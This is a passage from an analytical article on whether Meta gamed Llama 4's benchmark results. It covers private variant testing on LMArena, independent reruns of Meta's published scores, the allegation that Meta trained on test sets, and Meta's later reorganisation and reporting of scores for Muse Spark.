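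Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere develops language models and competes with Meta on LMArena. The authors disclose this and explain that they began the study because of their own experience as entrants. In late 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's open-weight models was appearing in relatively few battles. When they asked LMArena why, they learned that some developers were testing several versions in private. Cohere had an interest in showing that the leaderboard favored its larger rivals, so there is reason to examine the paper's interpretations closely. There is less reason to doubt the count, because the authors list every alias with sample replies and invite developers to correct any errors.

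### How much private testing helps

Singh and colleagues disagreed with LMArena most sharply about how much private testing can raise a rating. They simulated a developer whose versions had an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the developer tested more of them. In the revised paper of May 2025, testing 20 versions raises the top score by about 50 points. The original paper's simulation gave a gain of about 100, which is the figure LMArena disputed in its rebuttal.

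LMArena objected that the original graph had nothing to do with its leaderboard. The graph showed the largest of a set of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on 1200, so the result depended entirely on the width chosen for the curve. LMArena ran its own simulation based on real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the paper had confused random error in the ratings with real differences between the versions.

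The revised version of "The Leaderboard Illusion" in effect answers both points. Its new simulation generates individual battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, and an appendix treats identical and different versions separately. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 18 points. This is slightly high because their approximation, √(2 ln N), overstates the expected maximum for numbers this small. The exact value gives about 14 points. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on how much luck can contribute, and both estimates are much smaller than the Maverick gap.

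For versions that really differ, the appendix assumes that their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and estimates a gain of about 56. The exact expected maximum is about 47. About 43 of those 47 points would reflect voters' real preference for the chosen version over the average one, and about 4 would be luck, according to the standard formula for how far an extreme score tends to fall back on a second test. LMArena's complaint about an arbitrary variance is still partly valid here, because the authors chose the figure of 20, and a smaller one would have given a smaller gain.

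LMArena doesn't regard the real part of the gain as a distortion, and maintains that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement that The Decoder quotes, it said it is "a positive thing" if testing before release helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. LMArena also argued, correctly, that luck fades after publication because later votes play no part in the selection. Once a version has collected as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it, about half of the lucky excess is gone.

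Singh and colleagues are more concerned with the comparison between companies. In another of their simulations, one developer's models are slightly worse on average than a rival's, but the developer ranks higher because it tests several and publishes the best, while the rival enters only one. Anyone who treats the ranking as a comparison of the two companies' abilities will draw the wrong conclusion, although the winning model may well be the one that voters prefer.

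LMArena's defense works if developers release the version that wins, because visitors' votes then help people get a model they like better. Meta released a different version, so nobody could download the one that voters preferred in testing. The argument that a lucky score fades with more votes doesn't help much either, because Meta advertised the score of 1417 on launch day, before later votes could correct it.

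### Tests with Cohere's models

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to be finalists for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

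LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, and complained that the paper had omitted the intervals even though LMArena had supplied them. The revised paper includes them. Each copy's rating was uncertain by a little over 20 points either way, so the difference between the two had a standard error of about 15. A gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance in roughly a quarter of such tests. LMArena is right that the result is ordinary noise, but that is also the paper's point, since a developer that can hide the lower score publishes 1069 and benefits from the noise. The test confirms that the effect exists, but two copies are too few to estimate its typical size well.

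The two versions of the larger model give better evidence of a real difference. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but that does not rule one out. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large in about 3% of tests. This suggests that versions a company considers about equally good can differ by tens of points on LMArena. It lends some support to the 20-point spread in the paper's appendix, although one pair of models from one company is weak evidence for a general figure.

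### Who could test in private

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few favored companies. Its sample included no private models from academic laboratories, and Cohere had not tested any private models until it began the experiments for the paper.

LMArena denied any favoritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as LMArena's system could handle, and that larger companies test more models because they build more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. At about this time, LMArena said it had run more than 300 pre-release tests in total.

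Both accounts can be largely true, because private testing that is open to every developer still favors the companies that know how to use it. LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Cohere's nine tests don't settle the matter, because Cohere started testing in private only after its researchers learned of the practice in discussions with LMArena. But "The Leaderboard Illusion" shows only that private testing was uneven, and presents no evidence that LMArena turned anyone away.

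LMArena also disputed how much data open models received, objecting to a figure of 8.8% and giving its own as 40.9%. Much of the difference depends on which models count as open. The revised paper estimates that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models, such as Llama, another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. For Meta, whose models count as open-weight, the number of variants it tested matters more than the category.

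### Learning from the leaderboard's requests

Private variants also give developers data. Every battle sends a visitor's request to the competing models, and a developer that runs its own models can keep those requests. On 12 March 2025, three of Meta's private variants (goose, deep-inertia and consolidation) supplied 59 of the 304 answers in the paper's sample, almost a fifth.

These requests are useful to a developer because visitors will submit some of them again in later months. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models had received through LMArena. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

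To find out how much such data can help, the authors trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights. All three had the same amount of training, but the share of training data that came from LMArena was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from LMArena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
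|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training made the model better at the kind of request LMArena's visitors make, and its win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. But its scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it has a fixed set of requests and uses a language model as the judge instead of people. "The Leaderboard Illusion" answers this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and LMArena's. But a high correlation across models trained in ordinary ways may not hold for a model trained specifically on LMArena data, which may have learned to please the judge more than human voters. The claim of a 112% gain therefore applies only to ArenaHard. Still, the improvement is so large that a substantial,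 if smaller, gain with human voters seems likely.

If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o throughout, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on LMArena's scale. That is a high-end guess, but it suggests that training aimed at the leaderboard could quite plausibly produce a 145-point gap between two versions of Maverick. The paper contains no evidence that Meta used LMArena's requests in this way. Meta could also learn what people like in a chatbot from its own enormous user base.

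### Meta's variants and the score of 1417

After LMArena's rebuttal, Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented private testing as their first finding in their NeurIPS slides and said that it lets developers raise their scores. The conference abstract no longer names Meta, but refers to a provider that tested 27 private variants before releasing one model publicly, which took second place.

There is only incomplete evidence that Meta tested 27 candidates against each other and announced the one that scored highest, as that wording suggests. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, and they don't identify which alias, if any, belonged to the experimental Maverick. Some of the 27 may have been versions of Scout, another unreleased model or the Meta AI assistant, in which case fewer were candidates for Maverick's place. Meta might also have chosen its entry for reasons other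 than its score.

There is much stronger evidence that Meta tested many variants shortly before the release, that these differed noticeably in style, and that Meta could see how voters responded to them before deciding which score to advertise. A company in that position would have to make an effort not to be influenced by the results, so some kind of selection is likely. This fits LeCun's remark about using different models "to give better results", although he did not mention private testing. LMArena has the votes for every variant, and publishing them would show whether the experimental Maverick had scored highest.

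## Meta's table of standard benchmarks and attempts to reproduce it

Private testing on LMArena could raise Maverick's Arena score, but not its scores on standard benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. On the most serious reading of LeCun's remark, Meta raised those scores too, by using results from different checkpoints for different rows of its table. If so, the downloadable Maverick should score clearly below some of Meta's figures.

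### Meta's figures and test conditions

Meta's *Llama 4*, a product page for developers, gives these scores, in percent, for the chat versions of the two models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 80.5 | 74.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 69.8 | 57.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 43.4 | 32.8 |
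| MMMU | College-level questions about images | 73.4 | 69.4 |

The page mislabels the GPQA Diamond row as "DocVQA (test)", which is a test of reading documents. Microsoft's catalog page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces Meta's model card (the technical summary that accompanies the weights) and has the same figures with the right label.

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. According to LLM Stats, it has over 12,000 questions, each with ten answer choices instead of four, so guessing scores about 10%. On GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. For LiveCodeBench, Meta used problems dated from October 2024 to February 2025 and measured how often a single attempt passed. MMMU's questions require a model to interpret diagrams, charts and other images.

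Meta tested the models "zero-shot", meaning that the prompts contained no worked examples. It set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token, and did not use majority voting, in which a model answers repeatedly and the tester keeps the most common answer. For GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, where scores vary most from run to run, it averaged several runs. Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences in the hardware can change a long answer. All the tests used weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format.

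The GPQA figures support the claim about averaging. On 198 questions, 138 correct answers make 69.7% and 139 make 70.2%, so no single run over the full set can produce 69.8%. Nor can one produce Scout's 57.2%, which falls between 113 and 114 correct answers. Averaging makes it harder to publish one lucky run, but it would not prevent Meta from averaging several runs of the wrong checkpoint.

### How a rerun could expose a swapped checkpoint

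Suppose Meta had taken Maverick's GPQA Diamond score from a checkpoint with extra training in science. A tester could download the released weights, run them on the same 198 questions under the same conditions, and check whether their score fell short of Meta's by more than chance would explain.

For a test with n questions and a success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 69.8% on 198 questions, that is √(0.698 × 0.302 / 198), or about 3.3 percentage points. About 95% of results should fall within 1.96 standard errors, or ±6.4 points, so a single score from 63.4% to 76.2% would be compatible with Meta's figure.

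This margin is generous to Meta. It allows for luck in which questions ended up on the test, but every tester uses the same 198. Scores differ between reruns only because the model answers some questions inconsistently, and it gets many others right or wrong every time. Averaging several runs reduces the remaining noise. If several careful testers all got scores five points below Meta's, that would be suspicious even though each result lay inside the margin. Epoch AI, a research group, checks the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report by doing repeated runs of its own, because repetition shows how much a model's score varies.

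MMLU-Pro is a more sensitive test because its 12,000 questions reduce the margin given by the same formula to ±0.7 points. Two checkpoints of one model can differ by much more than that. In separate tables, Meta's model card lists MMLU-Pro scores of 62.9% for Maverick's base version with five worked examples and 80.5% for the chat version with none.

### Why the right weights can score too low

A lower score doesn't prove that Meta tested a different model from the one it released, because a tester can also get a poor score from the same model. The system prompt could be one cause. Meta's model card suggests one that tells the model it is "an expert conversationalist", able to switch between humor, empathy and problem-solving. Meta offers this as a template for products, and a tester who used it for an exam might get different answers from one who used no system prompt. A limit on answer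 length can also lower the score, since a model that reaches the limit before stating its choice gets no credit.

A program then has to find the answer in the model's text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, had trouble with this step in its first evaluation of Llama 4. The company's Intelligence Index combined seven tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, according to its *GPT-4.1 vs. Llama 4 Scout*. The Decoder reported on 7 April 2025 that Maverick had scored 49 on the index and Scout 36. Artificial Analysis then began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", and by 9 April Maverick had risen to 50 and Scout to 43.

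Scout's weights had not changed. The Decoder names only MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as affected, so if all seven tests counted equally, Scout must have gained about 25 points on each of the two to raise its index by seven. Compared with the first results, Meta's scores for Scout would have looked badly inflated. Maverick's score barely changed, presumably because it used the unexpected wording less often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes a commitment to "robust answer extraction methods" that don't penalize valid answers.

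Hosting is another source of error. A chat model's input needs markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and the model can perform badly if the host's software uses the wrong ones. *Llama4 Usage*, a guide for the model-hosting program SGLang, tells users to add a setting for Llama 4's chat format. Many hosts also store the weights with fewer bits per number to save memory, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. Meta released Maverick in an 8-bit format, FP8, as well as the 16-bit format bf16.

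Most of these mistakes lower a score, and few would happen to raise it to the developer's figure. A rerun that matches Meta's number therefore supports it much more strongly than a mismatch counts against it.

### Results of the independent runs

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional as well as academic tasks, published *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* on 7 April 2025, two days after the release. The company ranked Maverick fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Its separate results page, *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct FP8*, lists the 8-bit version's scores on all four of the main benchmarks.

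Design for Online's *Meta*, a page comparing models, republishes Artificial Analysis's scores for Maverick on three of these benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* adds a GPQA Diamond score. The developers of vLLM, another program for running models, tested the downloadable Maverick when they added support for it. SGLang's developers did the same and published their exact commands.

| Benchmark | Meta | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | vLLM | SGLang |
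|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | – | 80.2–80.4 | 80.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 67 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.4 | 43.1 | 39.7 | – | – | – |
| MMMU | 73.4 | 72.6 | – | – | – | – |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 90.0 | – | – | – | 89.3–89.4 | – |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 92.3 | 92.5 | – | – | – | – |

Meta's MMLU-Pro score is the best supported in the table. Some reruns scored higher and others lower, by at most 1.1 points. That gap is slightly larger than chance would explain on so many questions, but the testers' results differ from one another by as much, so their settings probably account for it. The 8-bit format seems to have had little effect, since vLLM got 80.4 with it and 80.2 to 80.4 with bf16.

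vLLM's result is not fully independent. Meta thanked vLLM as a partner in its launch announcement, and vLLM thanked a long list of Meta employees for, among other things, "extensive accuracy evaluation". This matters less than it might, because other testers got much the same score, and a skeptic with the hardware can rerun SGLang's commands.

GPQA Diamond gives critics of Meta their strongest evidence in the table. All three reruns scored two to three points below Meta's figure, a difference of four to six questions. Each gap is well within the ±6.4-point margin, but three shortfalls on the same questions suggest a real difference. The most likely cause is that Meta's prompt or its way of extracting answers suited its own model better. But these results can't rule out that Meta tested a checkpoint two or three points better at science than the one it released. Doing so would have gained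 Meta little, since Maverick at 67% would still have been far ahead of the 49.0% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest earlier model.

On LiveCodeBench, Vals AI almost exactly reproduced Meta's score, and Artificial Analysis's score was 3.7 points lower. A set of 300 problems would have a margin of error of about ±5.6 points at this level, and testers who use problems from different months are running different tests. These results make it hard to argue that Meta used a checkpoint specialized for programming on this benchmark.

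Meta is very unlikely to have filled Maverick's four main rows with the best scores from several quite different checkpoints. If it had, at least one score should have dropped sharply when outsiders ran the public file, and none did. Meta could still have gained a couple of points through selection, but outsiders can't distinguish a gain that small from a difference in method.

There is less evidence on Scout. SGLang got 75.2% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above Meta's 74.3%, and Scout's index score at Artificial Analysis recovered after the company corrected how it extracted answers. Some of the less prominent rows are also harder to verify. Meta describes its long-context scores, which measure translation using a book included in the request, as "internal runs".

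In the announcement, Meta also said that Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that it used to help train Maverick, beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Outsiders couldn't test this claim because Behemoth was still in training and its weights weren't available. But Meta published the results under Behemoth's name, so readers could tell they weren't Maverick's.

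### Poor results on tests that Meta did not report

Many people who tried Llama 4 in April 2025 thought it was much worse than Meta's table suggested, and results on several benchmarks supported their view. But where Meta had published no score for a benchmark, there was no result to reproduce. A low score on such a benchmark shows that the table gave an incomplete picture of the model, but it is not evidence that Meta used a different checkpoint to get the figures in the table.

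Programming is the clearest case. Epoch AI lists Maverick at 16% on Aider Polyglot, which requires a model to edit code in several programming languages, while an OpenAI model released later the same month scored 32%. On SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, Vals AI gives Maverick 18.4%, ninth of the ten models it had tested. These scores are compatible with Maverick's 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, because LiveCodeBench problems are self-contained and the model writes a new program to solve each one. To fix an existing project, a model has to find the right place in someone else's code, change it without breaking anything and return the change in a format that the testing software accepts. Someone choosing a model for daily programming work would reasonably care more about its ability to fix existing code.

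The results were even worse for long documents. Meta advertised Scout's "industry leading" capacity of 10 million tokens and said that Maverick beat comparable models on long-context benchmarks. Its evidence for Scout included a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to retrieve one planted fact from a very long text. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, set a harder test, in which a model has to follow changes through a story and separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%.

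Scout can accept 10 million tokens of text, but Fiction.live's results suggest that it fails to follow a story's plot at much shorter lengths. Faulty hosting may have contributed. Meta's design adjusts the model's attention mechanism for long inputs, and vLLM's command for running Scout with a million tokens explicitly turns this adjustment on. A host that left it off could have lowered Scout's scores, but that setting alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 points.

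Vals AI found a similar split, writing that both models "excel on public benchmarks" but did poorly on its private ones. Maverick came 28th of 34 on TaxEval and 37th of 54 on a test of contract law. Vals AI also mentions MedQA alongside these tests, though its questions come from medical licensing exams and are public. Maverick came last of 32 on MedQA, and Vals AI later listed its score as 43.3%. A model that gets 79% on MMLU-Pro probably knows more medicine than that, so the prompt or the answer format may have been at fault here too.

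*llama does not look good 4 anything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review, collected many weak results from outside Meta's table, including 4.38% for Maverick and 0.5% for Scout on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Maverick did better on LiveBench, a broad test, where it was "relatively okay", just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mowshowitz also complained that Artificial Analysis had confirmed the scores in Meta's table "only on the benchmarks Meta chose", and that Meta seemed to have carefully chosen which competitors to include.

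The criticism that Meta chose favorable tests is fair. Choosing tests is a simpler way to make a model look good than swapping checkpoints, and rerunning the tests won't expose it. But the four main benchmarks are standard across the industry, so Meta can't have picked them only because Maverick did well on them. The bigger problem is that Meta drew general conclusions in its announcement about coding and long-context ability from a few tests that don't measure them broadly.

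### The allegation that Meta trained on test questions

Soon after the release, a more serious accusation spread online. In an anonymous post in Chinese, someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta over the matter wrote that managers had suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training, the later stage of training that turns a base model into a chat model, supposedly to reach performance targets that the model was missing. The person's identity never became public, so the post is the only evidence that they had inside knowledge.

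According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the rumor sounded believable largely because people had noticed that the Maverick on LMArena behaved differently from the public one. Meta's use of a different version on a leaderboard understandably made people trust the company less, but it is no evidence about what was in either version's training data.

Al-Dahle, the head of the GenAI organisation, replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in The Decoder). A Meta researcher who had worked on post-training also denied the accusation and challenged the accuser to identify a test question in the training data. Both had an interest in denying it, but they put their names to a specific statement that former colleagues could contradict, whereas the accuser risked nothing and gave outsiders nothing to check. Mowshowitz, who was generally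 scathing about the release, assumed the accusation was "probably false" because he didn't think Meta would go that far.

The evidence only partly supports Al-Dahle's other explanation, that quality was uneven because hosts needed time to stabilize their software. Scout's jump at Artificial Analysis shows that early results could be badly wrong, but the fault there was in the scoring, not the hosting. Broken software should have lowered Maverick's scores on the standard benchmarks too, but Maverick was already doing well on those on 7 April, when Vals AI ranked it in the lower half on tax and contract law. Hosting faults can't easily explain why the same model did well on one set of short questions and badly on another.

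Meta could also have trained on test questions unintentionally. Developers collect text from all over the web, where benchmark questions circulate in papers, code repositories and discussions. Heise noted that accusations of this kind come up repeatedly, and not only against Meta. Maverick's training data contained about 22 trillion tokens, and Mowshowitz argued that at that scale a developer has to work hard *not* to train on benchmarks. He thought one set of results "sure looks like cheating", but added that carelessness about contamination, or repeated tuning to raise test scores, could have produced them. Al-Dahle's denial seems to refer to deliberate training on test sets, so it could be sincere even if the training data included some test questions.

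Outsiders can't settle the matter by searching Llama 4's training data. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University center that studies large AI models, gives Meta 0 for disclosing which public datasets it used for Llama 4.

Reruns also can't show whether Meta trained on the test questions. If it did, the released weights contain the memorized answers, and every rerun will reproduce the inflated score. A swap, which is what LeCun alleged, should make the released model score lower when rerun. The close matches on MMLU-Pro are therefore strong evidence against a swap but almost none against contamination.

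Testing for contamination requires questions the model can't have seen. LiveCodeBench comes close to meeting this requirement, because the problems Meta used all date from October 2024 or later and Maverick's pretraining data ends in August 2024. Maverick scored 43.4% on them against 27.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, an improvement that contaminated pretraining data can't easily explain. But the anonymous post was about post-training, which may have used material from after August 2024.

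Design for Online reports Artificial Analysis's figures for Maverick on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Maverick scored 39% on what appears to be the 2024 edition and 19.3% on the 2025 edition. The 2024 questions were online before Meta's cutoff and the 2025 competition took place after it, so contamination could explain the gap. However, each year's two papers have only 30 questions in total, so chance could produce a gap this large about one time in twelve, and the 2025 questions may have been harder. The AIME also isn't among the benchmarks in Meta's table.

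Vals AI's split between public and private tests could likewise have several explanations. Memorized answers would help only on the public tests. Legitimate training on the kinds of problems in public benchmarks would have the same effect, and Meta said in its announcement that it had concentrated post-training on harder prompts, partly to improve reasoning, coding and mathematics. Maverick may also just be weak in tax and contract law.

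LeCun was familiar with the problem of contamination. Heise noted in April 2025 that he had already criticized AI models in general for getting many of their results from what they had learned, without intelligence or reasoning. He could have accused the Llama 4 team of training on the tests, but the complaint reported from his interview was about using different models.

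## How Meta responded, from the 2025 reorganisation to its later models

LeCun also said that, as a result, Zuckerberg lost confidence and the GenAI organisation was sidelined. Meta did break up that organisation within five months of releasing Llama 4, but it is harder to establish that the benchmark scores were the reason, because Llama 4 disappointed people in other ways too.

### From the launch to the layoffs

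At the end of January 2025, Zuckerberg told investors, in remarks that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, that Meta had aimed with Llama 3 to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". He added that the larger model and the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were "looking good too". Meta released no reasoning models on 5 April, and the larger model, Behemoth, was still unfinished.

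In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release until autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. According to the newspaper, senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4 and were considering changes to its management. Meta never released Behemoth.

On 27 May, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, split the company's AI staff into two teams. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), which drew on his internal memo, says the aim was to release new products and features faster. Connor Hayes took charge of AI products, including the Meta AI assistant. The Llama models went to AGI Foundations, which Amir Frenkel led jointly with Al-Dahle, the former head of GenAI.

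In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang, its chief executive, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zuckerberg then placed Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Its TBD Lab took over work on the most advanced models, and FAIR continued exploratory research. In an August memo obtained by Business Insider, Wang told staff that Meta was dissolving AGI Foundations.

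Meta cut about 600 more jobs in October, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta pushes “year of intensity” with AI overhaul and job cuts* (2025). Wang told employees that each person on the smaller team could have a bigger impact, according to SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*. Axios reported at the time that the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. FAIR was a separate laboratory, so the cuts were not simply a punishment of the people behind Llama 4.

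LeCun was right that people had left. Al-Dahle became chief technology officer of Airbnb in January 2026, shortly after the interview appeared. But some departures had other causes. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, announced hers on 1 April 2025, before Llama 4 came out.

### Whether the scores caused the reorganisation

These events bear out LeCun's description of the organisation that built Llama 4 as "sidelined", which is, if anything, a mild word. The organisation first lost its products, then lost responsibility for Meta's main models, and by the end of August 2025 no longer existed as a separate unit.

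The timing fits LeCun's explanation less well. Seven weeks after the accusations began, Al-Dahle was still jointly in charge of Llama. If Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in April, he would probably have removed the person who announced the disputed score. Zuckerberg also sounded content with the first releases when he spoke to Patel in late April. The May memo does not refute LeCun, because large companies often take months to replace managers, and Al-Dahle had already lost the product teams and gained a co-leader. But it suggests that the scores alone did not cause the organisation's downfall.

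Two news reports suggest a simpler explanation for Meta's response, that Llama 4 was not good enough, and neither gives the benchmark scores as the reason. SlashGear reports that Zuckerberg was unhappy with his AI teams' progress, particularly with how few developers had adopted Llama compared with the models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans* (2025), drawing on CNBC's reporting, attributes Meta's retreat from open models to Llama 4's underperformance and to competition from Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek.

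By December 2025, Llama had almost disappeared from Meta's public plans. Benzinga notes that it was hardly mentioned on the October earnings call. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) describes a multibillion-dollar hiring spree and a successor codenamed Avocado, which many people inside Meta had expected by the end of the year but which had slipped to early 2026. Meta would not have needed to spend so much or change its strategy so completely if it had only wanted to discipline a few people over a leaderboard entry.

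According to Windows Central's *Former chief AI scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang young and inexperienced*, LeCun blamed the poor launch on mounting pressure from Zuckerberg and on the product teams' caution. So even in his account, the benchmark scores were only part of what went wrong. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, citing Business Insider, attributes Zuckerberg's frustration to disappointing progress on Llama and reports that he lost confidence after the accusations of benchmark gaming.

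The two explanations can both be true. If Zuckerberg had relied on favorable internal results when he promised investors that Llama 4 would lead, then learning that some of them overstated the model's performance would have damaged his trust in the people who supplied them, and the model's weakness would have damaged it further. That would fit LeCun's phrase about lost confidence. But nobody has published evidence of which results Zuckerberg saw before the launch or what he believed about them.

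Meta would probably still have looked for new leadership if Llama 4's scores had been entirely honest, because Behemoth was delayed and developers were slow to adopt the models. If the model had been strong, Meta might well have kept the team in place despite the same LMArena entry, since Zuckerberg spoke in April as if tuning for the leaderboard were a minor matter. The model's weak performance is therefore the better-supported main cause of the reorganisation, though the scores plausibly made matters worse.

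### Accounts from Tian and Wang

Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, wrote in a year-end summary for 2025 on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu that Meta had asked him at the end of January 2025 to join Llama 4 to "put out the fire". He said pressure from above made it almost impossible to refuse. He had considered four outcomes, depending on whether he agreed to help and whether the project succeeded. Meta laid him off in October, and he wrote that the actual outcome was a fifth that he had not considered.

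According to Tian, Meta was pulling in researchers from elsewhere to rescue Llama 4 at almost exactly the time Zuckerberg was telling investors that it was "making great progress". The project was therefore in difficulty more than two months before anyone outside Meta could question its scores, which supports the explanation based on performance.

His account also supports the view that Meta started late on reasoning models. Tian specialized in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that developers use to teach models to reason. He said the problems he worked on during those months included the stability of such training and methods for producing long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January, only days before Meta called on him, and OpenAI had released one the previous September. If Meta was still working on these basic problems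 at the end of January, it had little time to finish a reasoning model by April.

Tian describes an emergency, which would give a team more reason to make its results look better, but his summary doesn't confirm that anyone manipulated them. He also doesn't explain the fifth possibility. Readers might take it to mean his own dismissal after helping, which would fit LeCun's claim that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. His dismissal is weak evidence of a purge, though, because the same round of layoffs affected FAIR researchers who had no part in Llama 4.

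Wang joined Meta after Llama 4 launched, so he can describe why Meta wanted him but did not witness how it tested the model. *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, SuanNi's summary of his interview on the podcast Core Memory, reports him as saying that Llama 4's trajectory directly triggered his move because it showed that Meta's AI work was no longer at the cutting edge. The summary is second-hand, and Wang has an interest in describing what came before him as a failure. Still, his explanation, like those in the press, concerns the model's quality, and the summary does not mention its scores.

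Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees, describes his appointment as a bet that an outsider who brought urgency could succeed where the established AI organisation had struggled. This account again agrees with LeCun that Zuckerberg had lost confidence, but it does not establish why.

### Replies to LeCun's interview

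Meta, Zuckerberg, Wang and Llama 4's former leaders do not appear to have publicly answered LeCun's remark about the scores. The Decoder's report on the interview contains no comment from the company. A July 2026 Fortune article, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026), mentions the Llama 4 accusations and quotes the denial that a former Meta AI executive gave in April 2025.

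That denial was about training on test sets, which LeCun did not allege. Meta's April 2025 admission that it used a custom version on LMArena is more relevant to his claim, but the company has not said publicly whether it used a different version for any other benchmark.

The silence of Meta and the former team members doesn't mean they agreed with LeCun, nor does it count against him. Meta had little to gain from a public argument with a famous departing scientist, especially one who had criticized Wang in the same interview and had left on terms he called good. The former team members may have had contracts that restricted what they could say, or simply new jobs.

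### How Meta reported Muse Spark's scores

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Its weights are private, unlike Llama's. Readers need to check the settings behind its scores. *Life After Llama* gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9% in its "thinking" mode, whereas Meta reported 58% in a "contemplating" mode. The 18-point gap is larger than most differences between competing models, but Meta disclosed which mode produced the higher score.

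Meta gave much more detail for the next version. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, is more than 100 pages long, mostly on safety, and describes how the company obtained each score on its general benchmarks. Meta ran all its own tests of the model through its API, the service that outside developers' programs use to send requests to the model. It used the "xhigh" setting, which lets the model reason at great length before answering. Developers could therefore request the same model at the same setting, although they would have to pay for the reasoning.

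Outside organisations supplied Meta's score on six of the 19 benchmarks:

| Who supplied the score | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | MCP Atlas (using software tools), SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) |
| Vals AI | Finance Agent v2 (financial analysis), VibeCodeBench v1.1 (building web applications) |
| Artificial Analysis | GDPval-AA (professional tasks) |
| JobBench's authors | JobBench (white-collar work) |
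| Meta | The other 13, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE v1.1 and Humanity's Last Exam |

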